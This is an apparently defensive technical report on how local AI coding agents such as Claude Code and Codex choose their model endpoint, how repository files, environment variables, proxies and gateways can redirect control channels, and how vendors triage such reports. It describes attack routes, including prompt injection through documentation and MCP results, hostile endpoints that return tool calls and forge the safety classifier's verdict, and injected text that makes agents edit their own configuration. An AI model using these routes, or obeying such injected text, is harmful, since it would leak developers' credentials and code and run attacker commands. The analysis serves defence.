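# Security of control channels and endpoint configuration in local AI coding tools

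## How a local coding agent connects to its model and its user

A local coding agent is a program that runs on a developer's computer and uses a large language model to work on source code. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the agent sends it text over the network and acts on the replies. The network address the agent sends these requests to is called its endpoint. The endpoint is configurable in both Claude Code and Codex.

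The endpoint address matters for security because the agent sends source code and a credential to it and receives commands from it. Anyone who changes the address may collect the code and credential and choose the commands, even when the model is sound and the user is careful.

### One request through the agent loop

Engineers call the cycle of request, action and new request the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex. The agent assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions, a list of the tools available to the model, and a note that gives the current folder and the user's shell. It sends the prompt to the endpoint as an HTTP request with a credential attached. The reply may be a message for the user, which ends the turn, or it may contain a tool call, a structured request that the agent run a command, edit a file or use another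 tool. The agent carries out the tool call on the developer's machine, appends the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the endpoint. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a small bug fix, in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model's first reply contains a tool call to run the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures. The next reply contains calls to read auth.ts and its test file, so Claude Code reads both from disk and sends their contents to the model. In the third turn, Claude Code edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which now pass. The last reply is plain text telling the user that the bug is fixed.

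After the user wrote one short sentence, the agent sent two source files and the output of the test runs to the server at the endpoint. The server's replies caused the agent to change a file and start a program twice.

Bolin explains that each Codex request repeats the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their output, so Codex does not rely on the server to remember earlier requests. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. One reason for this design is that it makes it simpler to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. Repeating the conversation also means that a stranger who receives only one request, late in a session, receives much of what the agent has read.

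### The address and the credential

The base URL is the configurable first part of the endpoint. Claude Code reads it from the variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL and adds a fixed path for each kind of request. In Codex it is part of a "model provider", which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* defines as a base URL, a protocol, an authentication method and optional extra headers. The address varies even without custom settings. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) lists one address at chatgpt.com for users who log in with a ChatGPT account, another at api.openai.com for those with an API key, and a third on localhost, the user's own machine, for a local model. Several files and variables can supply the base URL, and each tool has its own rules for which takes precedence.

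The agent sends its credential in an HTTP header, a labelled line that precedes the body of the request. This is usually the Authorization header, which carries the word "Bearer" followed by a token. Claude Code can also send a key in the x-api-key header, and Anthropic documents which setting fills each header. Both headers carry a bearer credential, a key or token that works for anyone who has it, including someone who copied it, because the server requires no further proof of ownership.

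The address and the credential are separate settings, so a user can change one without the other. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, if a user changes only the base URL, requests go to the new address, but a saved login to claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, stays the active credential. Anthropic supports this arrangement so that subscribers can connect through a gateway, a service that forwards the agent's requests to model providers.

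More commonly, a gateway uses two credentials. It issues one to the developer and keeps the other, the key to the provider's account, which it attaches to each request it forwards. Someone who steals the developer's credential can then do what that developer could do through the gateway, but does not get the provider's key, which stays on the company's server.

Changing the base URL redirects only some of Claude Code's traffic. Version checks still go directly to Anthropic, and so do safety checks on the host names of web pages it is about to fetch. Blocking or watching those connections would reveal little about where the source code is going.

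### Why the far end has power over the machine

The model channel is the connection over which the agent sends context to a model and receives text and tool calls. It resembles the connection between a browser and a website, except that a coding agent is designed to let the model run commands on the computer, which browsers are carefully designed to prevent web pages from doing.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, call the coding agent the most acute case of a more general problem, because its tools can run shell commands and install software packages, which gives a tool call the same authority as the developer. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. For most developers, that includes pushing code to shared repositories and, if they have stored the keys, logging in to company servers.

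Nothing in a tool call ties it to a particular model. Codex works with any endpoint that implements the right protocol. Anthropic tells gateway operators that Claude Code treats the host behind a custom base URL as the Claude API and cannot detect what is behind it. The host could be a simple program, with no language model, that returns well-formed tool calls, and it would work until the user noticed that the answers made no sense. An intermediary that forwards requests to the real model and occasionally alters a tool call would be much harder to notice.

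In Codex, some tool calls have less than the developer's full authority. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. The sandbox typically limits commands to the current workspace and blocks network access. But Bolin notes that it applies only to Codex's own shell tool, not to third-party tools. A sandboxed command can also still make a hostile edit to a source file in the workspace, and that edit may leave the machine with the developer's next commit. Data can leave too, because the agent sends the command's output to the endpoint even though the command itself cannot open a connection.

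### Approval and auto-approval

Most agents can ask the user for approval before they run a tool call. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, only reads go ahead without a prompt. Even in this mode, which prompts most often, the agent can send a project file to the endpoint before the user has approved anything, so approval limits what the agent does to the machine much more than what it discloses.

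Auto-approval is a mode in which the agent runs tool calls without asking the user. Claude Code's auto mode passes most actions to a classifier, a second model that blocks the ones it rates as risky. This mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Another Claude Code mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Codex can be set never to stop for approval, or to send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. OpenAI reports that with the reviewer agent, Codex stops for a human roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.

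The companies have a reasonable case for the change, because people are poor at reviewing permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But their refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is consistent with people getting used to clicking through dialogs.

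The classifier may not do as well against a hostile endpoint, because it is itself a model that the agent reaches over the network. According to Anthropic's guide for gateway operators, when Claude Code uses a gateway, the classifier's requests go through it too. Someone who controls the base URL could therefore supply both the dangerous tool call and the verdict that it is safe. The 89% comes from an experiment in which nobody had tampered with that connection. Fixed rules that the tool applies on the developer's machine, such as a ban on a particular command, do not have this weakness.

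### The steering channel and MCP servers

The agent can also receive commands from the user's end through the steering channel, which carries prompts, approvals and changes of mode from a person or program. This channel involves no network when the developer sits at the keyboard. Many developers now want to start a task at their desk and supervise it from elsewhere, so the agent needs a second connection.

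Claude Code's Remote Control links a session on the developer's machine to a phone or a browser. According to Anthropic, the local session opens no port for incoming connections. It registers with Anthropic's servers over HTTPS and polls them for work, and the servers relay messages between the session and the other device. From the phone, the developer can send prompts and files, switch models or stop a background task, while commands still run on the developer's machine. Anyone who can write to this channel can instruct the agent as the user. Remote Control is unavailable when the base URL points to a host other than Anthropic's own.

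The model channel and the steering channel are both control channels, meaning that the party at the other end can determine what the agent does. A prompt on the steering channel still passes through a model that might refuse it, while a tool call on the model channel does not pass through another model. A redirect is a change that connects either channel to a party the user did not choose.

Connections to MCP servers differ from the model channel because the agent sends tool requests to the server, whereas it receives them from the model. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as access to a database or a weather service, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin shows that Codex lists these tools with its built-in ones. The model's reply names the tool, the agent calls the MCP server, and the server returns a result. A malicious server can put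 misleading text into that result in the hope that the model will act on it. This is a serious and well-known problem, but the model may ignore the text. (An MCP server that runs on the developer's machine can also do harm directly, as any program can.) An attacker who controls the far end of the model channel doesn't need to mislead the model, because the replies sent from there are the tool calls.

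### What TLS proves

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code encrypts prompts and replies in transit with TLS, the protocol behind https. TLS also authenticates the server. The client takes the host name from the address in its configuration and requires a certificate for that name, signed by a certificate authority that the computer already accepts. Someone who intercepts the traffic on a café's wireless network has no such certificate, so the connection fails.

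Certificate validation confirms that the agent has reached the host named in its configuration, but it does not establish how that name got there. An attacker who replaces the provider's address with that of their own server can obtain a valid certificate for their domain, because a certificate authority checks control of the domain, not the owner's intentions. The agent then connects and every check succeeds. The encryption still protects the developer's code from third parties, but the attacker can read it. To detect the change, the user would have to look at the address. Claude Code displays a custom base URL on a status screen that the user has to open.

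The client's TLS session also ends at the first host. If that host is a gateway, it opens a separate encrypted session to the provider and holds the whole conversation in plaintext. Even an honest gateway needs this access, because it has to read a request to forward it under another credential. Xie and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell whether the gateway returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

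### Why the endpoint is configurable at all

Hard-coding the provider's address into the program would be the simplest defence, but it would shut out many users who have ordinary reasons to use a different one.

Company gateways are probably the most important case. According to Anthropic, a gateway keeps the provider's key on a server, lets the company attribute usage to each developer and set budgets, logs every model request, and often lets the company switch providers without changing anything on developers' computers. When a developer leaves, the company revokes one credential. Some organisations run their own gateway, and others rent one. Cloudflare, for instance, offers a gateway that Codex reaches through a changed base URL.

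Other companies buy access to models through a cloud provider they already have a contract with, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These services have their own addresses, and the customer can often choose which region handles the requests, which matters to firms that must restrict where their data goes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code includes the region in each request on Google's platform, and a gateway that serves some models from another region needs a separate setting for each of those models.

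Using a local model, which keeps code from leaving the machine, requires a custom address. Codex has built-in provider names for Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models on the user's own computer. Developers of the tools also need the setting for testing. A comment in *feat: honor OPENAI_BASE_URL*, an older change to Codex's source code, lists a mock server among the setting's uses. A mock server returns prepared answers, so a test costs nothing and gives the same result each time.

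A legitimate gateway and a hostile server can look identical to the agent. Each is an unfamiliar host that has a valid certificate, accepts the credential, reads the source code and returns tool calls in the right format. They differ in who chose the address, and the agent can infer that only from where it found the setting.

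## Where the endpoint address comes from and which source wins

Claude Code and Codex can each take a base URL from several places: the program itself, the environment, the command line, the user's configuration file, a file in the repository, and configuration that an organisation installs. When these sources give different URLs, the order of precedence matters for security, because different people can write to different sources and a repository file may come from a stranger.

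### The possible sources

| Source | In Claude Code | In Codex | Who can write it | Does it travel with a repository? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in default | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's own addresses | The vendor | No |
| Environment variable | ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL | None in the documented order | The user, or a program that starts the agent | No |
| Command-line option | --settings | --config, --profile | Whoever writes the launch command | Only inside a script |
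| User file | .claude/settings.json in the home directory | .codex/config.toml in the home directory | The user, or a program running as the user | No |
| Project settings | .claude/settings.json in the project | .codex/config.toml in the project | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Yes |
| Personal project file | .claude/settings.local.json | None in the documented order | The user, or Claude Code itself | Not normally |
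| Machine or organisation | Managed settings | /etc/codex/config.toml, and constraints in requirements.toml | An administrator | No |

Claude Code's personal project file is meant to stay on one machine. According to Anthropic, the first time Claude Code writes one, it adds the file to the user's global git ignore list. A file created by hand doesn't get this protection until then, and a repository can contain a committed copy, so the file's name doesn't prove that the user wrote it. Claude Code accounts for this when applying permission rules. It applies the rules in an untracked copy at once, but if git tracks the file, it waits until the folder is trusted.

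Managed settings usually require administrator rights to change, because the file sits in a system directory such as /etc/claude-code on Linux. The exception is Windows, where Claude Code can also read policy from the individual user's part of the registry, but only when no administrator-level source exists.

### Claude Code

A developer can set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL by exporting it in the shell or by adding it to the env block, a list of variables inside a settings file. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*, an export applies only to that terminal session and the programs started from it, so an editor opened from the dock does not receive it. However the user starts Claude Code, it reads the env block.

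If the shell and the settings file both set the variable, the settings file takes precedence. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code writes each env entry into its own process environment, replacing any value inherited from the shell. Many other command-line programs let the shell override the file. A developer may therefore export the right address and see it printed in the terminal while Claude Code uses a different one from the settings file.

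Exceptions include sessions started by the Claude desktop app, where the environment the app builds takes precedence over the settings files. The shell also takes precedence for some settings other than the address. For example, an exported ANTHROPIC_MODEL overrides the model key in any settings file.

The settings files can also disagree with one another. Anthropic ranks them in this order, highest first:

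1. managed settings
2. settings passed on the command line with --settings
3. the personal project file
4. the shared project file
5. the user file

Claude Code applies this ranking to each variable separately. If the project file contains only an address and the user file contains an address and a token, Claude Code takes the address from the project file and the token from the user file, then sends the user's token to the project's address.

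Ranking project-level values above user-level ones makes sense for most settings. A team wants everyone who clones a repository to get the same permissions and plugins, and Anthropic's example of a conflict is about whether to show tips while the model works. For an endpoint address, the same ranking lets a file from the repository override an address the user chose deliberately.

Anthropic doesn't let project files set certain variables "that a checked-out repository shouldn't control", including the tokens for a claude.ai login and the variables that determine where Claude Code stores its files. ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL is not among those named, but the list is explicitly partial. The gateway guide is better evidence, because Anthropic tells developers there that they can put the base URL in the personal project file. Claude Code applies the same exclusions to the personal and shared files, so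 a shared project file can almost certainly set the address too.

Anthropic has been stricter with some comparable settings. Files checked into a repository can't set the self-hosted environment where a user's cloud sessions run, because they could then send sessions somewhere the user didn't choose. They also can't relabel the entries in the model menu.

In an interactive session, the project's address takes effect only after the user has trusted the folder. In scripted mode, Claude Code never shows the trust dialog and applies the project's variables at startup. It also watches the settings files while it runs and updates the session's environment when they change. Pulling a colleague's commit could therefore change the address in a running session, although some features read their variables only once and would keep the old value until the next launch.

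Deleting an entry, unlike changing it, doesn't take effect until the user restarts Claude Code, so a suspicious address removed from a file remains in the running session.

Developers who reach Claude through a cloud provider use other variables for the endpoint address, so checking ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL alone doesn't show where their requests go. For example, ANTHROPIC_BEDROCK_BASE_URL replaces the address of Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosted models. Amazon's software library also reads its own variables, such as AWS_ENDPOINT_URL, which can send Bedrock traffic elsewhere.

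Claude Code can also get a gateway address through its login screen, using the forceLoginGatewayUrl setting. Anthropic allows this setting in managed settings on the machine or, if there are none, in the user file, but not in a project file. By default the login screen connects only to gateways on private network addresses, though an administrator can add public address ranges that the organisation uses internally. Anthropic mentions no similar restriction in its entry for ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL.

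### What the status screen shows

The /status command opens Claude Code's status screen. According to Anthropic, the screen includes a base URL line only when a custom address is set. With a cloud provider, the address appears under that provider's name instead. Another line identifies the active credential, such as a token from ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN or a claude.ai login.

The screen is less helpful for finding out where an address came from. It lists the settings files Claude Code loaded but, as Anthropic notes, not which file supplied each key. A developer who finds an unfamiliar address has to open the files and look. Claude Code already shows the source of a less sensitive setting, since the startup header names the file when the model is set in project or managed settings.

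### Codex

Codex offers two ways to change the address. The key openai_base_url replaces the base URL of the built-in OpenAI provider. The key model_providers defines additional providers, but an address set there has no effect until a separate key, model_provider, selects that provider. A custom provider can't take the name of a built-in one, so nobody can redefine "openai" this way. Codex's built-in Amazon Bedrock provider accepts only a region and an AWS profile, not an arbitrary address.

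OpenAI's *Config basics* gives the order of precedence, highest first:

1. command-line options
2. the selected profile, a named set of settings that the user can switch on
3. project files
4. the user file
5. the system file, /etc/codex/config.toml on Unix
6. built-in defaults

Codex loads every .codex/config.toml from the project root down to the current folder, and the file closest to the current folder takes precedence. It loads these files only in projects the user has trusted.

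This order has no separate level for environment variables. The code change that made Codex use OPENAI_BASE_URL predates openai_base_url, the setting OpenAI now recommends for the built-in provider.

On this order alone, a trusted repository could replace the user's address, as it can in Claude Code. Codex prevents this with a list of keys that it ignores in project files. When it finds one, it prints a warning at startup. As of May 2026, OpenAI listed nine:

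| Ignored key | What a project file could do if Codex accepted it |
|---|---|
| openai_base_url | Move the built-in OpenAI provider to another address |
| chatgpt_base_url | Change the address used for the ChatGPT login |
| experimental_realtime_ws_base_url | Change the address of the experimental realtime connection |
| model_providers | Define a provider with its own address and credential source |
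| model_provider | Select a different provider |
| profiles | Define a named set of settings that includes any of these |
| profile | Switch on a set that the user made for another purpose |
| otel | Send telemetry to a different collector |
| notify | Run a notification command on the user's machine |

OpenAI says Codex ignores these keys so that project files cannot redirect credentials, change how Codex authenticates to a provider, or run notification and telemetry commands on the machine. The list has to be long because several keys can produce the same result. If Codex ignored only openai_base_url, a repository could still select a test provider that the user had defined earlier. Allowing model_providers would be worse, because a provider's definition can name the environment variable from which Codex reads the credential, so a repository could choose both which secret to send and where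 to send it.

The weakness of a list of forbidden keys is that project files can change any new setting that affects an address until a developer at OpenAI adds it to the list. Claude Code's exclusions have also grown over time. Project files could set the variables that export session content until version 2.1.251, and most of the variables that direct telemetry until version 2.1.282.

Codex's rule also means that teams sharing a gateway can't put its address in the repository. Each developer has to add it to a personal file, or an administrator has to install a system file. But the rule also prevents any of these keys in a cloned repository from changing where the developer's requests go. That seems worth the inconvenience, since a gateway address rarely changes and a developer usually needs to set it only once.

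### An example with four sources

Suppose a developer at a company opens a client's repository. The tool's built-in default is its vendor's address. The developer's shell still exports the company's retired gateway, old-gateway.example.com. The user file contains the current gateway, gateway.example.com, and the repository's project file contains client.example.com. In Claude Code, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL sets all three custom addresses. In Codex, the two files use openai_base_url, and the shell exports OPENAI_BASE_URL.

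| Situation | Address Claude Code uses | Address Codex uses |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session, folder not yet trusted | gateway.example.com | gateway.example.com |
| Folder trusted | client.example.com | gateway.example.com |
| Folder trusted, and the developer also passes own.example.com on the command line | own.example.com | own.example.com |
| Folder trusted, but the user file has no address | client.example.com | OpenAI's default |

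Until the developer trusts the folder, neither tool applies the address in the project file, and both use the company gateway set in the user file. In Claude Code, the gateway address has already replaced the shell's value. Once the developer trusts the folder, Claude Code switches to the client's address in the project file, which ranks above the user file. Codex also reads the project file after that, but it ignores the file's openai_base_url, prints a warning and keeps using the company gateway.

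The last row is less certain for Codex. Under its documented order, it uses the built-in default, but a version that still supports OPENAI_BASE_URL would use the retired gateway.

In the second row, if the user file also contains the company gateway's token, Claude Code sends that token to client.example.com. This can happen by accident, since the client may have committed the address of its own gateway for its own staff. The developer can restore the company's address for this project in the personal project file, which ranks above the shared one, but has to notice the problem first. Setting the company's address in managed settings would prevent the problem, because an address there overrides all the others in Claude Code.

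### Editors, desktop apps and automated builds

An agent's source for the endpoint address can depend on how the developer runs it. Claude Code's rules differ between the terminal, the VS Code extension, the desktop app and GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for GitHub repositories. Codex uses the same configuration layers in its terminal program and its editor extension, although the extension doesn't support profiles.

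| Tool | Setting | Sources | May a repository set it? | What the tool checks | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal | ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL | Shell, command line and settings files | Almost certainly | Folder trust in interactive sessions; a managed list of providers, if there is one | Late 2026 |
| Claude Code, VS Code extension | claudeCode.environmentVariables | VS Code's user settings | Not stated | That a credential is present | 2026 |
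| Claude desktop app | Third-party inference configuration | An administrator, or a form in the app | Not through Claude Code's settings files | Whether an administrator's configuration exists, which makes the form read-only | 2026 |
| Claude Code, GitHub Actions | ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL | The env block of the workflow file | Yes | That a credential is present | 2026 |
| Codex, terminal and editor extension | openai_base_url, model_providers | Command line, user file and system file; profiles in the terminal only | No | Folder trust, then the list of ignored keys | May 2026 |

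"Not stated" means Anthropic's gateway guide doesn't address the point. Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot in VS Code, OpenCode and Cline may not follow the same rules as Claude Code or Codex.

In GitHub Actions, the endpoint address is normally set in the repository, because the workflow file that starts the job is stored there. Anyone who can change that file can change the endpoint, so protection has to come from controlling who can edit workflows and which workflows receive the credential.

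Programs can also start Claude Code through Anthropic's Agent SDK. In the TypeScript version, setting the env option replaces the inherited environment, while in Python, it adds to that environment. A TypeScript program that sets one unrelated variable can therefore lose the gateway address, and the agent then uses the default address unless a settings file supplies the gateway's. For a company that requires all traffic to pass through its gateway, this is also a failure, even though no attacker is involved.

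### Settings that redirect traffic indirectly

An HTTP proxy can change the traffic's path without changing the base URL. Anthropic says that Claude Code sends its requests, including those to a gateway, through the proxy specified in the variable HTTPS_PROXY. For an https address, the agent asks the proxy to open a connection to the endpoint's host, then sets up TLS with that host through the proxy. Whoever runs the proxy can see which host the agent contacts and how much data it sends, and can block the connection, but can't read the source code or alter a tool call.

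A certificate setting can remove that protection. If the agent also trusts a certificate authority that the proxy's operator controls, the proxy can present its own certificate for the provider's host name, then read and alter the traffic as a gateway can. Many companies do this to inspect what leaves their network. An attacker who controls both the proxy and certificate settings has full control of the model channel. The base URL still shows the provider's correct address, so a check that compares the configured host with an approved list would pass.

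Claude Code's status screen can show a proxy's URL on a separate line from the endpoint address, so a developer should read both. The proxy variable can also be set in an env block, which passes it to the commands that Claude Code starts. A package installer that honours the variable would then use the same proxy.

Anthropic's published list of variables that project files cannot set does not include HTTPS_PROXY, but the list is partial. Claude Code runs a separate proxy for sandboxed commands. This proxy can decrypt HTTPS traffic, but Anthropic explicitly says that a repository can neither enable decryption nor supply a certificate authority for it.

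Some gateways decide where to forward a request by reading a custom header, which Claude Code can add through ANTHROPIC_CUSTOM_HEADERS. Changing this header may send the request to a different provider or account, even though the agent still connects to the same gateway. Like other project variables, headers set in a project file take effect in an interactive session only after the user trusts the folder.

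Both tools can also export telemetry to a separate destination through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs and measurements to a collector. A hostile collector can receive sensitive data, but it can't return tool calls, so this connection is not a control channel. In Codex, the export is off by default and leaves out prompts unless the user includes them. According to OpenAI, the record of each tool call still contains a snippet of the output, which could be a few lines of source code. The export settings, including the collector's address and the certificate authority that Codex should accept for it, are all under the otel key, which Codex ignores in project files.

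Claude Code now ignores most telemetry variables in project files as well, including those for the collector's address, its certificate and the content to record. It still accepts a few values that turn telemetry off. This policy is stricter than its apparent treatment of the base URL, although the model endpoint receives far more of the conversation and can send commands back. An interactive session shows a notice when a project file contains one of these telemetry variables. Scripted mode shows no notice, so Anthropic advises teams to check after an upgrade that their collector still receives data.

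## Who can redirect a channel, and when that is a vulnerability

A change counts as a redirect if it makes a control channel end at a party the user did not choose, whether or not the base URL changes. The channel ends at the machine that decrypts the traffic, even if that machine then forwards every request to the real model. A proxy that only passes encrypted bytes along is not the end of the channel.

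According to Anthropic, administrators can distribute a gateway address that Claude Code picks up at startup. A developer who uses such a gateway on a company computer counts as having chosen it, even without typing the address or looking at it, because they have accepted that the company configures the computer. A definition that counted every managed gateway as a redirect would be useless. The client's gateway address in the earlier example does count as a redirect, although the client meant no harm, because the repository replaced the company gateway that the developer had chosen.

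If a gateway the user chose starts altering replies, this is not a redirect, because the channel still ends in the same place. It can do just as much damage, so a threat model has to include the gateway's operator.

### Four ways to the same harmful command

A developer asks an agent to fix a build that fails because a library is missing. An attacker wants the agent to run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. This task suits the attacker because the fix requires installing something.

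The attacker could use prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. The attacker adds a note to the library's documentation telling anyone with this error to run a certain installer. The agent reads the page and sends it to the real model. The attack works only if the model follows the note and replies with the harmful tool call.

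An attacker can also use a malicious tool. For example, an MCP server that the developer added to look up build errors can return the same advice as text or, if it runs on the developer's machine, start the attacker's program itself. Anthropic reviews connectors before it lists them in its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server.

Redirecting the model channel sends the request to the attacker's server, which returns the harmful tool call, perhaps with a plausible sentence about the missing library. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, draw the same distinction for gateways: in prompt injection, an attacker tries to influence what the provider's model produces, while an intermediary can change a harmless reply after the model has produced it. Training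 a model to resist hostile text therefore doesn't help. Requiring the user's approval might help, but the user would be judging the command next to an explanation that the attacker also wrote.

Redirecting the steering channel falls in between. The attacker writes instructions as if they were the user, but the real model could still refuse them. If the agent asks for approval, the attacker also answers that request.

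An attacker can deliver ordinary malware without any of this. The attacker publishes a version of the library whose installation script starts the program, and the agent installs it, as a developer fixing the build by hand would have done.

An attacker can also chain these routes. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how hostile content, such as tool output, can get agents including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline to edit their own configuration files, and demonstrates a successful attack on Cline. An ordinary prompt injection has to work again in each new session, but an edited configuration file survives a restart. If the edit changes the endpoint address, the attacker has to fool the real model only once, because later sessions no longer reach it. In Codex, the edit would have to be in the user file, since Codex ignores address keys in project files. *All Your Claude Are Belong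 To Us* (Holmwood, 2026) describes a similar risk for the steering channel, where injected text could tell Claude Code to connect to an attacker's server, and the attacker could then control the agent remotely.

Studies of agent security often leave out redirects. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and that attackers can influence the agent only through untrusted inputs. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) focuses on malicious content from web pages, repository files and third-party skills. These limits are sensible for research on how agents handle hostile text, but a defence that works well within them may do nothing against a server that has taken the model's place.

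### Attacker positions

An attacker's options depend mostly on what they can already write to. The table treats each position separately, although a real attacker may hold several.

| Position | What they can set | What they can gain | Boundary they cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository contributor | Project settings, build scripts and text the model reads; the endpoint address in Claude Code but not in Codex | Credential, source code and tool calls, until someone removes the setting and restarts the agent | From a shared repository into the developer's account |
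| Author of a link or web page | Text the model reads; launch options, if the tool handles links badly | With text, whatever the model agrees to do; with launch options, possibly commands | From the web into the developer's account |
| Controller of the launch environment | Some or all variables and launch options | Credential, source code and tool calls, for as long as the value remains in place | None if they can already run programs as the user; otherwise, from limited access into the user's account |
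| Program already running as the user | Anything the user can change | Little that it couldn't get directly, though perhaps more quietly | None on the machine |
| Network attacker | Nothing in the tool's configuration | Host names and traffic volume; everything, if the connection lacks TLS | From the network into the channel, but only if TLS is absent or broken |
| Gateway operator | The gateway's own forwarding and replies | The developer's gateway credential, source code and tool calls | No technical one, but the operator exceeds what the user agreed to |

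A repository contributor doesn't need access to the developer's machine to redirect a channel. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* points out that anyone with commit access can edit the project settings.

Some links open a local program and pass it data. Whoever writes the link normally controls only that data, but a flaw in Claude Code let them change its settings too. According to Aikido, a security company, Claude Code looked for settings among its launch arguments without checking whether the text it found was a settings option or part of another option's value. The injected settings could include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at points such as the start of a session. The flaw affected versions up to 2.1.117, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.118. Anthropic says that settings passed at launch can include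 any key allowed in the user file, so a link could presumably have changed the endpoint address as well, though an attacker who could already run commands through a hook had little reason to do so.

Control of the launch environment varies more than control of the other positions. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) lists four places that can supply Claude Code's environment variables: a shell profile, an .envrc file that sets variables for one folder, a development container's definition, and an automated build's environment block. A shell profile is a script, so anyone who can edit it can run commands as the user, while an environment block may hold only names and values. The .envrc file and the container definition can come with a repository, and a contributor to that repository may then be able to change the launch environment.

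A network attacker can block the model channel but normally can't read or change it. The main exception is when the endpoint address starts with http instead of https. Backslash Security used an http address in its tests, and Claude Code sent the credential to it. A company that gives its internal gateway an http address exposes the whole conversation to anyone on the network path between the developer and the gateway.

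The network attacker could also try to add a certificate authority to the developer's computer. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* notes that anyone able to do this can make other changes too, including to the browser itself. An attacker who can do this therefore has more than network access.

The gateway operator can access the plaintext without changing anything on the developer's machine. Researchers have caught a few gateways abusing this access.

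### The argument from prior control

Backslash Security told Anthropic that Claude Code sends a developer's saved login token to whatever host the base URL names. Anthropic rated the report "Informative". Its reasoning for addresses set in the shell was that a command-line tool is supposed to read its environment, and that anyone who can set a variable in someone's shell already controls the machine. Backslash Security accepts this argument for the shell, but not for addresses that come from a repository.

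Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To set the address in a user's shell, an attacker must control that user's environment.
2. An attacker who controls the environment can run any program as the user.
3. A program running as the user can already take the credential, read the source code and run commands.
4. A behaviour is a vulnerability only if it gives an attacker something they could not already get.
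5. Therefore, sending the credential to an address set in the shell is not a vulnerability.

Software companies have used arguments like this for years. In *Starting on the other side of the airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2022) tests a report by asking who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023) applies the same questions to a report in which an edited configuration file made a program run a command. The attacker gained nothing, because only the user or an administrator could edit the file, and either could have placed a script in the user's Startup folder instead. Browser makers take a similar view. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* lists local attacks among the common reports that don't earn a reward, and Google's *Attacks working only when sharing local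 account with the attacker* says that sharing an account with a skilled, malicious user is inherently risky.

#### Control of a variable and control of the machine

The weakest part of Anthropic's argument is the inference that someone who can set a variable can also run any program. The httpoxy vulnerability in web servers is a counterexample. Some servers copied a header from each incoming request into the variable HTTP_PROXY, which many programs use to choose a proxy for outgoing connections. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a remote attacker without an account could use this to direct the server's connections to a host of their choice. The attacker could set that one variable but could not log in to the machine, so it would have been unreasonable to dismiss the report on the ground that the attacker already controlled the server.

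An attacker who can set any environment variable is in a much stronger position. *Save the Environment Variables* explains how an attacker can make a legitimate program load malicious code by changing the variable that holds the location of the Windows system folder. The attacker must also place that code where the program can read it, which is often easy. Anthropic's inference is roughly right for such an attacker.

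Evidence from Claude Code supports both sides. NVD's *CVE-2026-35020*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let a local attacker run commands by manipulating the TERMINAL variable. In the affected versions, someone who could set that variable could therefore run programs as the user. But the flaw also received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10. If control of a variable always amounted to control of the machine, the attacker would have gained nothing from the flaw, and it would not have been a vulnerability.

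Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes how an attacker can reach the same flaw through a repository by including a file that sets TERMINAL. The attacker starts with no access to the developer's machine.

Access to settings can be equally powerful. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could influence Claude Code's authentication settings inject shell commands. An attacker with that access could run commands without a redirect. A redirect gives new power to an attacker who can change the address and little else. For example, a build system might let a support engineer use a web form to edit a few of a job's variables, including the base URL, but not the job's steps. That engineer can't run a program on the build machine, but by changing the base URL can receive the job's credential and send tool calls to the job.

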